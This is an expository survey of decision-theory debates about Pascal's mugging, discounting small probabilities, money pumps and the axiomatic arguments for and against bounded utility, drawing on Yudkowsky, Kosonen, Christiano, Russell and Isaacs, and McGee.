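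The penalty also interferes with science. In the same dialogue, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Present-day humans would then have an enormous influence on the future, so the penalty requires the agent to reject the equations however well they fit.

Smaller stakes don't cause this trouble. Yudkowsky estimates that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that the prior probability of being one of the early humans whose actions decide its future is about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which looking around a room provides if almost no one except an early human would have that experience.

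Yudkowsky considers two ways to make the agent less stubborn. The first is to follow the arithmetic. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying, the agent's credence in his promise to save N people rises from 1/N to 10^9/N. The expected gain is then a billion lives for five dollars, so the agent should pay. Its behaviour now depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. But the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying, which Yudkowsky admits he finds suspicious.

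The other is to reconsider the prior. A person who sees the sky open should conclude that a credence of 1/N was a mistake in the first place. The mugger has a good answer to this, which is that a coherent agent can't wait for the evidence. For any claim H and evidence E,

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H | E).

If an agent thinks the sky has a 10^−20 chance of opening, and would give the mugger a 1 in 100 chance of being honest if it did, then its current credence that he is honest must be at least 10^−22. That is enough to make the agent pay if the mugger promises a large enough reward.

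Yudkowsky accepts that this policy is incoherent but defends it as a result of limited computing power. He compares it to a mathematician who gives a theorem a credence of 50% and raises it to 91% after seeing a helpful lemma. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the mathematician's credence changes as soon as the lemma comes to mind, whereas Yudkowsky wants to imagine the hole in the sky and work out the right response without changing the prior until the sky really opens. He still sees no better candidate for a prior than one that penalizes both leverage and complexity.

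### Ignoring small probabilities in choice

An agent can avoid these questions about belief by keeping its credences as they are and ignoring the smallest ones when it chooses. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this as a solution to the St. Petersburg game. Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximize expected utility in such games are highly likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued for a weaker version, in which agents may ignore small probabilities but need not.

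In the simplest form of the view, the agent discards every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility. Kosonen gives three thresholds from the literature. The last column of the table shows how much the St. Petersburg game would be worth under each threshold if utility were equal to money.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
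|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, which reasonable people ignore | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | $17 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Subjective, within reason | $50 |

These are plausible prices for a ticket. Pascal would also keep his wallet, since his credence in the mugger's promise was one in 10 quadrillion, which is below all three thresholds.

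Pascal can still change his mind, unlike an agent with a credence of 0. If the mugger passes a test that an honest magician would be 100 times more likely to pass than a liar, Pascal's credence rises to about one in 100 trillion. That is above Monton's threshold, so the promised 10^18 days now count in full and Pascal hands over the wallet.

This example also shows that discounting doesn't eliminate recklessness. With unbounded utility, a gamble on a large enough prize is better than any given sure good, even if the chance of winning is just above the threshold. Kosonen points out, following Beckstead and Thomas, that a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance doesn't seem any more worth chasing than a slightly smaller one. A vague threshold might make the cutoff less abrupt.

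Raising the threshold creates the opposite problem. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore a risk that small. But pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never face, and few people would call that a mistake.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive a threshold from the idea that results average out in the long run. Suppose someone accepts one deal every second for 60 years, and each has a 10^−21 chance of success. After about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that none has paid off is still 0.999999999998, so this person's results would not average out within a lifetime. The post suggests ignoring an event if it is expected to happen less than once in a lifetime. The post acknowledges that this rule would be a reason not to wear a seat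 belt. Ignoring only events expected to happen fewer than 0.001 times in a lifetime would avoid that result, but the figure would be arbitrary.

Commenters on the post raise further problems. If a person lives for 80 years, a terrible event that happens every 80.01 years on average would not count, but one that happens every 79.99 years might dominate every decision. One commenter describes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets, in which one randomly chosen holder must pay $20,000 and the others each receive $1. People who ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk will all take a ticket, and the organizer will make $10,001.

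Another commenter offers a threshold of one in ten billion. The commenter reasons that nearly that many people are alive, that at least one of them probably has experiences with no connection to reality, and that nobody can be sure they aren't that person. This is a reason to keep credences from getting too close to 0 or 1, much as Cromwell's rule does, but it doesn't explain why an agent should ignore the small credences that remain.

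### Dividing outcomes and violating dominance

The probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose bad eating habits add a one in a million risk of each of a million diseases. An agent that ignores improbable outcomes will ignore every disease if it considers them separately, but not if it considers the risk of getting at least one, which is about 63%. Dividing up time raises the same difficulty, since a risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable states inescapably depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

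Kosonen mentions a possible solution, which is to count outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. However, small differences in utility can still divide an outcome into pieces that are each below the threshold. Consider two prospects that depend on one toss of a fair coin:

- A pays 1,000 units for heads and 1 unit for tails.
- B pays 1 unit for tails. For heads it pays 1,000 units plus a bonus, drawn at random from 10^16 different amounts between 1 and 2 units.

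B is better than A if the coin lands heads and equally good if it lands tails. But each of B's possible payments for heads has a probability of 1 in 20 quadrillion. An agent with Monton's threshold ignores all of them, so it violates dominance by valuing B at 1 unit and A at 500.5.

A simpler violation occurs when an agent is indifferent between a tiny chance of a prize and no chance at all. The agent can correct this by using the outcomes it ignored to break ties, but that doesn't help with A and B, which aren't tied.

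Tail Discounting, one version of the view, avoids both problems. The agent orders the outcomes of a prospect from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. In B, this removes a few of the largest bonuses and part of the chance of getting 1 unit, so B still ranks above A.

### Money pumps and accumulating risks

Tail Discounting is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have had for free. Kosonen attributes this to a violation of independence. Putting a gamble inside a larger gamble lowers the probabilities of its outcomes, and any of them will fall below the threshold if the larger gamble makes the original one unlikely enough.

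Suppose an agent uses Buffon's threshold, and utility equals money. It holds a ticket that pays $10 if two coins both land heads. It learns that if they do, it will be offered a 1 in 5,000 chance of $1 million in exchange for the $10. It knows it would accept, because even after subtracting the ignored 1 in 10,000 from the probability of winning, it would value the gamble at about $100. Before the toss, however, this plan gives it only a 1 in 20,000 chance of the million, which it ignores. Without the offer, the ticket is worth about $2.50, so the agent will pay $1 to have the offer withdrawn, even though it could avoid the exchange for free by turning the offer down later.

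An agent with enough resolve could decide in advance to refuse the exchange and stick to that decision. But after two heads, it would have to turn down an offer it now thinks is worth ten times what it has.

The same conflict affects Pascal's test of the mugger. A dishonest mugger has a 1% chance of passing, and if he passes, Pascal will give him the wallet. Before the test, Pascal ignores the chance that the mugger is honest, so he expects nothing from the test except a 1% chance of losing his money. He should therefore pay a little to avoid it. An agent who ignores a possibility may have a reason not to investigate it, though he can still learn about it by accident.

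Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. According to Cibinel, letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help, because one of the two problems always returns.

Small probabilities can also add up across people. In Kosonen's asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, and using it has a small cost. Suppose there are 100,000 systems with independent chances of 1 in 20,000. If every operator tries, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. But if each operator applies Buffon's threshold, none will try.

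The operators could avoid this disaster by asking whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. Then what each operator should do depends on how many other systems there are. If there were only one system, its operator should do nothing. Kosonen points out that this makes a person's obligations depend on the choices facing distant strangers they cannot affect.

The reverse can happen with harms. If someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, everyone enjoys a moment of excitement and each person's risk of injury is below the threshold. Each person would calculate that the shot is a good thing, yet the bullet will very probably hit someone.

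Recent authors disagree about whether to accept these serious drawbacks. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the common-sense view that a tiny chance of a vast good does not always beat a guaranteed smaller one. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, permissivism, which allows an agent to leave some gambles unranked, so rationality requires neither pursuing extreme long shots nor rejecting them. Tarsney also offers a refined form of discounting, Quantile Discounting, to those who still want to reject fanaticism.

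Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that an agent who is uncertain which view of risk is correct should follow fanaticism. Suppose an agent has a 1% credence in fanaticism and weights each view by how much is at stake if that view is correct. If the prize is large enough, fanaticism will outweigh all the other views. A discounter can reply that this weighting assumes the method in dispute, because it applies expected value to the choice between theories.

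### Conditioning on what one knows

Another approach replaces the numerical threshold with knowledge. The agent conditionalizes on everything it knows, then maximizes expected utility. Pascal plausibly *knows* that the mugger will not return with a thousand quadrillion happy days, so the promise gets probability 0 and adds nothing to expected utility. A pilot doesn't know that the engine will keep running, and so has to allow for engine failure.

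This zero need not be permanent, because the agent can lose knowledge, as on Williamson's account of evidence. If the sky opened, Pascal would no longer know that the mugger was lying. The method thus avoids the stubbornness of Pascal's muggle. It also explains why an agent may ignore a possibility, which a figure like 1 in 144,768 does not.

It is less clear that knowledge can make the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game finite. The player would have to know that the coin won't land tails, say, 50 times in a row. That is like knowing that a lottery ticket will lose, and many philosophers deny that anyone can know this before the draw, however long the odds. If they are right, the game's expected utility is still infinite.

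If people *can* know that a ticket will lose, Kosonen shows that they are open to another money pump. A player guesses seven lottery numbers and can hold one of two tickets:

- Ticket A pays a great prize if all seven guesses are correct.
- Ticket B pays a modest prize if at least five are correct.

Suppose the lottery draws seven numbers from 40. Ticket A pays $100 million for getting all seven right, which has a chance of 1 in 18,643,560. Ticket B pays $1,000 for getting at least five right, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,647. The player knows that ticket A will lose but does not know that ticket B will. If utility is again equal to money, ticket A is worth nothing to the player and ticket B is worth about 61 cents.

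The player holds ticket B and will be offered ticket A in exchange if at least five guesses are correct. On learning that at least five were correct, the player would no longer know that ticket A had lost. The chance that all seven guesses were right would then be 1 in 11,320, which would make ticket A worth about $8,800, so the player would accept the exchange. But the player now knows that ticket A will lose, and foresees giving up a winning ticket for it. The player will therefore pay a few cents to prevent the offer, even though refusing it would cost nothing.

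The pump works because the player knows something but is unsure whether that knowledge will survive new evidence. Kosonen notes that the KK principle, on which anyone who knows a claim also knows that they know it, might rule this out. The player would then either not know that ticket A will lose or know that both tickets will lose, and would have no reason to pay in either case. But Williamson rejects the KK principle, so anyone who adopts his account of evidence would need another way to stop the pump.

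## The axiomatic arguments for bounded utility

Agents who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps because their preferences violate independence. Kosonen writes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which lead to expected utility, also imply a bounded utility function. If so, an agent who ignores no probabilities and maximizes unbounded expected utility violates the axioms too. Whether the axioms imply boundedness depends on which gambles the agent's preferences must cover.

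### Gambles with finitely many outcomes

Suppose again that outcomes are numbers of happy days and that u(n) = n. If every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, each gamble's expected utility is a finite number, and ranking gambles by these numbers satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for numbers. Independence holds because replacing part of a gamble with something better raises its expected utility.

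Continuity also holds. Let A be a trillion happy days, B ten days and C one day. A one-in-a-billion chance of A, with C otherwise, is worth about 1,001 days, which is better than B, while a one-in-a-trillion chance, again with C otherwise, is worth about 2 days, which is worse. However large A is, a small enough chance of it is worth less than B, so the axioms put no limit on utility here.

### Continuity and the St. Petersburg game

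A St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2^n happy days is better than 100 happy days for certain, and 100 days are better than one. Continuity then requires that some positive chance of playing the game, with one day otherwise, be worse than 100 days for certain.

No such chance exists. Suppose first that the chance is one in a million and that the game stops after 100 million tosses, giving nothing if there have been no heads. This shortened game is worth 100 million days, so the chance of playing it is worth 100 days. The one day received otherwise adds almost another day, for a total of nearly 101. The full game never gives less than the shortened one and sometimes gives more, so a one-in-a-million chance of the full game is also better than 100 days. The same proof works for any other probability p if the shortened game lasts at least 100/p tosses, so continuity fails.

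The proof applies expected utility only to gambles with finitely many outcomes and uses dominance for the rest, so it applies even to an agent that refuses to give the full game a value of plus infinity. Such a game can be constructed from any utility function with no upper limit, and a matching game of losses from any with no lower limit. With bounded utility, expected utilities stay finite and continuity still holds.

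An agent could instead give up continuity, which already conflicts with dominance when possible events have probability zero. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) think theorists assume a closely related axiom mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. Convenience is a poor reason to call an agent irrational, so the argument for bounded utility needs other premises.

Robert Aumann's argument for a bound appeals to intuition. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes it this way: if utility were unbounded, then for any positive chance, some prize would be so good that a person should trade a long and happy life for a gamble with that chance of winning the prize and death otherwise. The paper points out that this argument doesn't work against infinite utilities, because if a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better, no prize can justify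 the gamble. Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about such cases because people are bad at judging large quantities. In one experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000.

### Savage's seventh axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Savage's first six axioms, P1 to P6, yield a probability for each event and a utility function whose expected value ranks acts with finitely many outcomes in order of preference.

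The seventh axiom, P7, extends this ranking to acts with infinitely many outcomes. If an act f is at least as good as getting each of act g's possible outcomes for certain, P7 requires f to be at least as good as g. Likewise, if f is no better than any of those outcomes, it must be no better than g. For example, someone who would rather have a week in Rome than any prize in a raffle should also prefer the week in Rome to a raffle ticket.

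P7 seems harmless, but Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Savage's seven axioms together imply bounded utility. The proof compares two St. Petersburg gambles. In outline:

1. Suppose utility has no upper bound, and let f be a St. Petersburg gamble with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, in units of utility. By comparison with its shortened versions, f is better than any of these prizes for certain.
2. Let g be the same gamble, except that heads on the first toss pays 4 units instead of 2. The two acts differ only in that case, and g is better there, so g is better than f. This follows from Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence.
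3. Every prize in g is finite, so f is better than each of them for certain. By P7, f is at least as good as g, which contradicts the second step.

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound to two features of Savage's framework. The states can be divided into infinitely many events of positive probability, and the agent must have preferences over every act, that is, every way of assigning outcomes to states. Together, these features guarantee that f and g are among the options.

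Dropping P7 from Savage's axioms allows unbounded utility, but the remaining axioms don't guarantee that expected utility matches the agent's preferences about gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has the same gap, since it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Neither theorem therefore supports maximizing unbounded expected utility in the St. Petersburg game.

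### A gamble that is better than itself

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a proof that doesn't use continuity. It doesn't assume a utility function either, or even complete or transitive preferences. It shows that three conditions cannot all hold:

- Antisymmetry: A is never better than B while B is also better than A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an outcome X₀ and an endless list X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the last. This means that X₁ for certain is worse than an even chance of X₂ or X₀, X₂ is worse than an even chance of X₃ or X₀, and so on. X₀ itself is worse than an even chance of X₁ or X₀.
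- Countable dominance: improving each of infinitely many prospects improves any probability mixture of them.

Consider the gamble

G = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₃ + …

One can also write it as

G = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

In the second line, X₀ has a probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which is ½. X₁ has a probability of ¼, X₂ of ⅛, and so on. Every outcome has the same probability as before, so both lines describe the same gamble.

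Both lines have a first part with probability ½, a second with probability ¼, and so on. The second line replaces the first line's X₀ with an even chance of X₁ or X₀, its X₁ with an even chance of X₂ or X₀, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so by countable dominance the second line is better than the first. But both lines are G, so G is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

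Suppose that X₀ is worth 0 and the later outcomes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

| Probability | First line | Value | Second line | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | 0 | X₀ or X₁ | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | X₁ | 1 | X₀ or X₂ | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | X₂ | 3 | X₀ or X₃ | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | X₃ | 9 | X₀ or X₄ | 13.5 |

Multiplying the first line's values by their probabilities gives 0 + 1/4 + 3/8 + 9/16 + …, and the second line gives 1/4 + 3/8 + 9/16 + …. These are the same series, apart from the 0 at the start. The series diverges, because each term is one and a half times the previous one. If it converged, the two totals could not be equal, because every term in the second line is larger than the corresponding term in the first.

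The proof only regroups probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference. It never adds up utilities, so it doesn't rely on the kind of reordering that can give contradictory totals for the Pasadena game.

The outcomes don't have to double in value either. Suppose each is only 1% better than the last, measured from X₀. Then each outcome is more than twice as good as the one 70 places before it, so taking every 70th outcome gives a list of the required kind. The argument therefore applies to any agent who would always give up a little probability for a large enough increase in the prize. Christiano notes that this is close to an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, who derive a contradiction from recklessness and transitivity.

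### Arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes

An agent can avoid this contradiction by treating all infinitely good gambles as tied or incomparable. It then violates countable dominance, because it does not prefer such a gamble plus a small bonus in every possible case to the gamble alone. But it can keep the weaker principle that a mixture is better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is better than that outcome.

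Christiano's second proof shows that even this principle fails if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Let X₀ be worth 0, and let Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and so on be worth 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on. Consider

H = ½Y₁ + ¼Y₂ + ⅛Y₃ + (1/16)Y₄ + …

One way to group the outcomes is

H = ¾(⅔Y₁ + ⅓Y₂) + (3/16)(⅔Y₃ + ⅓Y₄) + …

The first bracket is worth 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 and the second is worth 6 − 9 = −3. All the brackets are worse than X₀, so H is worse than X₀. But one can also set Y₁ aside and start pairing from Y₂:

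H = ½Y₁ + ⅜(⅔Y₂ + ⅓Y₃) + (3/32)(⅔Y₄ + ⅓Y₅) + …

Y₁ is worth 1, the first bracket is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and the second is worth −18 + 27 = 9. Every part is better than X₀, so H is better than X₀. Treating infinitely good gambles as tied doesn't help here, because the agent would still have to rank H both above and below an ordinary outcome.

Christiano says he has become more sympathetic to giving up dominance, so he offers another proof with a premise he finds harder to reject. The premise is that if an agent is indifferent between X₀ and each of several gambles, it should be indifferent between X₀ and any mixture of them. The outcomes are now worth 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. With the same probabilities as in H, the terms of the sum are ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + …. In the first grouping, every bracket is worth 0, so the gamble is exactly as good as X₀. In the second, there is a half chance of Y₁ and every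 other part is worth 0, so the gamble is better than X₀.

In a follow-up, Christiano weakens dominance further by replacing "better" with "at least as good". For an agent whose utility is unbounded only above, he has to add transitivity and a condition that any mixture of a better and a worse prospect lies strictly between them. Without that condition, the agent could satisfy the remaining axioms by being indifferent between all gambles with infinite expected utility. If utility is unbounded in both directions, he needs only transitivity and the weakened comparison with a fixed outcome.

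Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities. But he grants that people may have such preferences, in which case telling them to reject the premise doesn't help much. He suggests they might do better to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities and look for another way to describe preferences about uncertain situations.

### Paying to avoid information

Russell and Isaacs reach a similar result but pay more attention to why an agent should care. They begin with a player who values every dollar equally. To this player, a St. Petersburg ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, is better than the ticket. Whatever outcomes one adds, none is worth exactly as much as the ticket. Russell and Isaacs conclude that new kinds of infinite number cannot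 supply the ticket's value if they are to behave like the utilities of outcomes.

Their main principle is countable independence, which extends ordinary independence from finite to infinite mixtures. If each of the prospects X₁, X₂, X₃, … is no better than its counterpart among Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, …, then a mixture of the Xs is no better than a mixture of the Ys with the same probabilities, and it is worse if at least one X with positive probability is worse than its counterpart.

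Any gamble that is better than all of its own outcomes violates this principle. The St. Petersburg game is a mixture of its prizes and also a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so the principle again implies that the game is better than itself.

A money pump shows what this violation can cost. Suppose the player holds ticket A for a St. Petersburg game and doesn't yet know the result. A trader holds ticket B for a separate game with the same odds and prizes. If they meet, the trader will reveal what A pays, then offer B in exchange for A plus $100. The player can pay $50 now to avoid the meeting.

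1. Suppose A turns out to pay $16. B is worth more to the player than any finite sum, and so more than $116. The player will make the exchange. The same is true if A pays $1 million, or any other amount.
2. The player can therefore predict that the meeting will end with ticket B and a loss of $100. Avoiding it leaves ticket A and a loss of $50. The two tickets are equally good in advance, so the player pays the $50.
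3. But the player could have met the trader, learned what A paid and kept it. That would have been $50 better whatever the result.

A player who doesn't plan ahead can lose money in another way. Suppose the trader instead offers B plus $100 for A, and the player takes a $50 taxi ride to accept. On arriving, the player learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still unresolved and seems worth more than $116, so the player refuses the trade and goes home with A and $50 less. The player would have done the same whatever B had paid.

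A player with enough resolve could plan to keep A and then refuse the exchange, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for every choice except the first.

The player would even exchange any known result for a one-in-a-million chance of playing a new game, since that chance is also worth more than any finite sum. If a player who would make this exchange whatever the result should also be willing to make it before learning the result, then a one-in-a-million chance of the game is at least as good as the game itself. An agent who prefers playing the game for certain to having a small chance of playing it cannot accept that conclusion.

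Russell and Isaacs add that an agent who maximizes ordinary finite expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid free information. I. J. Good proved this in the 1960s, under idealized conditions. The St. Petersburg player also has to reject good advice. A friend with the same credences and values who had secretly learned what A pays would always recommend paying $100 to exchange A for B. The player, who doesn't know the result, considers that a bad trade. Rejecting the advice seems unreasonable, because the friend otherwise agrees with the player and knows more.

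### What countable independence permits

These arguments support what Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness, a condition slightly weaker than a bound on numerical utility. It forbids any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some baseline. The function u(n) = n violates Limitedness because the number of days, n, can keep doubling. Someone who prefers one thing *infinitely* more than another can still satisfy it.

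Suppose someone can visit an aquarium, visit a park or stay at home, and considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park. We can write each gamble as a pair of numbers, the probability of the aquarium and then the probability of the park. This person compares gambles by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. A 1% chance of the aquarium, (0.01, 0), is therefore better than a certain trip to the park, (0, 1). Continuity fails because any chance of the aquarium, however small, beats the park. Yet countable independence holds, because both numbers always lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be doubled forever.

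Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that this example is typical. Complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when they can be represented by giving each outcome a sequence of bounded real numbers, possibly infinitely long. The agent averages these numbers position by position and prefers the lottery with the higher average at the first position where the averages differ. If the preferences are also continuous, only one position matters, and the result is ordinary bounded utility.

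Russell and Isaacs find one consequence of the theorem surprising. An agent may consider today's happiness infinitely more important than tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely more important than the next day's, and so on forever. But the reverse order, in which each day matters infinitely more than the one before, violates countable independence. A sequence must have a first number, so there must be a most important level. Infinite values therefore don't help someone who wants happy days to keep adding value without limit, because each level is still bounded.

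### McGee's infinite Dutch book

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee offered another argument for a bound, using infinitely many bets on a single series of coin tosses. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* presents them as bets on when a fair coin first lands tails, with the stakes below.

| | Tails first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
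| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of 1 unit. Bet 2, for example, has a half chance of losing 4 and a quarter chance of winning 12, so it is worth −2 + 3 = 1. But the loss on each bet from the second onwards cancels the win on the bet before, and someone who accepts them all loses 1 unit whatever happens.

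Together, the first n bets amount to a single bet that loses the agent 1 unit unless the first tails comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2^n. For n = 10, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 11,263 units, and the expected gain is 10 units. As n increases, the expected gain keeps rising while the chance of winning approaches zero.

A bound on utility prevents this. Suppose that utility equals winnings up to 1,000 units and stays at 1,000 above that. The first six bets are then worth 6 units, the first seven about 6.8, and the first eight only about 2.9. Among plans to take the first n bets, the best is to stop after seven. Lopez-Wild gives the general reason, which is that if the running totals stay within fixed limits, the expected value of all the bets is the limit of the expected values of the first n. McGee's running totals have no such limits, so their expected values rise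 forever while the full set is worth −1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply that an agent who considers each bet favourable need not accept them all. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, she does better by taking one more piece. Yet taking every piece is disastrously worse than taking any finite number. She should choose between complete plans, even though none is best.

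The apple is finite and the story involves no gambles, so the trouble does not come from unbounded utility. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky (2008) makes the same point with repeated trades: an agent can exchange 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then that for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. An agent whose utility never exceeds $1 can still postpone the payment forever. Yudkowsky would take a vast but finite number of McGee's bets, accepting that a larger number would have been better.

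This is a good reply when the agent can choose the whole set of bets at once. But if the offers arrive one at a time and the agent cannot commit to stopping, each new bet still looks favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a perfectly rational agent can lose here because it cannot bind its future choices.

Russell and Isaacs argue that neither part of the reply answers their money pump. Their player has only a few plans, and none dominates meeting the trader and keeping A, so the problem does not come from the lack of a best option. One can still defend the earlier and later choices as each rational, like the moves of two players in a game that leaves both worse off, but the same defence would excuse agents who violate ordinary independence. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for a bound than McGee's.

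### Must preferences cover every infinite gamble?

All these proofs require the agent to have preferences about gambles such as G and H. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, showed how to avoid that requirement. His axioms apply to a chosen set of gambles, which may include some with infinitely many outcomes. They guarantee that every gamble in the set has a finite expected utility, without requiring utility to be bounded.

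For example, the set could contain every gamble whose expected absolute utility is finite. A gamble that pays n happy days with probability 1/2^n belongs to it and is worth 2 days. Any mixture of two gambles in the set is also in the set, so the ordinary independence and continuity axioms make sense. But infinite mixtures may fall outside it. Guaranteed prizes of 2 days, 4 days, 8 days and so on all belong to the set, but mixing them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces the St. Petersburg game, which does not. Christiano's gambles fall outside the set for the same reason.

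*Utility need not be bounded* proposes a similar change to Savage's system. It gives the St. Petersburg game a secondary status and excludes versions whose prizes alternate between gains and losses, much as mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral. The paper argues that theorems like Fishburn's of 1970 then fail to show that utility must be bounded, because a different choice of axioms avoids the bound.

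These systems are consistent, so rationality in the thin sense of obeying some coherent set of axioms does not require bounded utility. But it is difficult to ensure that the agent's real options stay inside the permitted set. De Blanc's theorem shows that if an agent has a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function, none of its untried options has a finite expected utility. The agent could therefore never use a theory restricted to finite values to choose what to try next.

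Limiting every choice to finitely many possible outcomes helps little. Christiano gives the example of parents deciding how to raise a child who might one day face any of infinitely many decisions, each with its own outcomes. The parents' choice then has infinitely many possible outcomes. They could sort these into finitely many groups, but to assign a value to each group they would need preferences about the mixture of outcomes in it.

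### From finite to infinite mixtures

The other premise in dispute is that the reasons for accepting ordinary independence also support the countable version. Russell and Isaacs think the best ones do. According to the money-pump argument, agents should not choose a worse plan just because they are about to learn something, and this applies however many things they might learn. Someone about to look out of a window, for example, has no finite list of everything that could be outside.

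They acknowledge that some other arguments for independence, including those based on the long run or on accepting many bets at once, don't extend as easily to the countable version. People who already reject ordinary independence, perhaps because of Allais's paradox, have no reason to accept the countable version either. The argument is aimed at orthodox expected utility theorists, who can't easily accept money pump arguments when there are finitely many outcomes but dismiss them when there are infinitely many.

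Yet some unbounded preferences seem sensible. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah saying that however small a chance is, as long as it is above zero, he would rather have that chance of enough extra years of life than a certain dollar. This is a form of recklessness, so his utility must be unbounded. Russell and Isaacs agree that these preferences seem fine, and say they are "not sure what to think".

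In a reply to Christiano's follow-up, Toby Ord questions how much anyone should infer from such cases. The St. Petersburg game produces strange results under many theories, so he thinks it is weak evidence against any one of them. He compares rejecting a theory on this basis to rejecting a moral theory for its strange verdicts about infinite populations when every rival gives strange verdicts too. He suspects that rules devised for finite cases need adjusting for infinite ones. For example, he is sympathetic to the sure-thing principle but would not apply it to gambles that are better than all their possible results.

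Christiano answers that the case with both good and bad outcomes leads to a contradiction, not just a strange result. He also denies that the problem is confined to exotic games. He became unhappy with unbounded utility when he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress, with utility proportional to population size, and could not find a sensible way to get a coherent answer.

Ord's restriction removes the proof that the St. Petersburg game is better than itself. But it does not change what the player holding ticket A would do after learning the ticket's result, so the player still has a reason to pay $50 to avoid learning it.

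## What bounded utility costs and whether it is a principled answer

If utility is bounded, no gamble can be better than all of its own outcomes, so the player with the St. Petersburg ticket has no reason to pay to avoid learning its result. But bounded utility leads to some strange choices of its own. Suppose an agent cares only about x, the number of good lives in the world, and its utility function is

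u(x) = x / (x + K), where K is ten billion.

Ten billion lives then have a utility of 0.5, a trillion lives have 0.9901, and no number of lives reaches 1.

### What the bound prevents

Every gamble over numbers of good lives now has an expected utility between 0 and 1, so no expected utility diverges. A St. Petersburg game that creates 2^n lives with probability 1/2^n is worth about as much as 33 lives for certain.

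The agent also turns down some gambles that look attractive. It prefers a trillion lives for certain to a 99% chance of any larger number, because that chance contributes at most 0.99 to expected utility.

The agent will still give up a sure thing for some long shots. In a world with no lives so far, one life for certain has a utility of about 10^−10. A one-in-a-billion chance of 1.2 billion lives is worth slightly more, so the agent gives up the certain life. It would not give up that life for a 10^−20 chance of anything, because such a chance is never worth more than 10^−20. The threshold is a chance of 1 in K + 1, or about one in ten billion, below which no prize is large enough.

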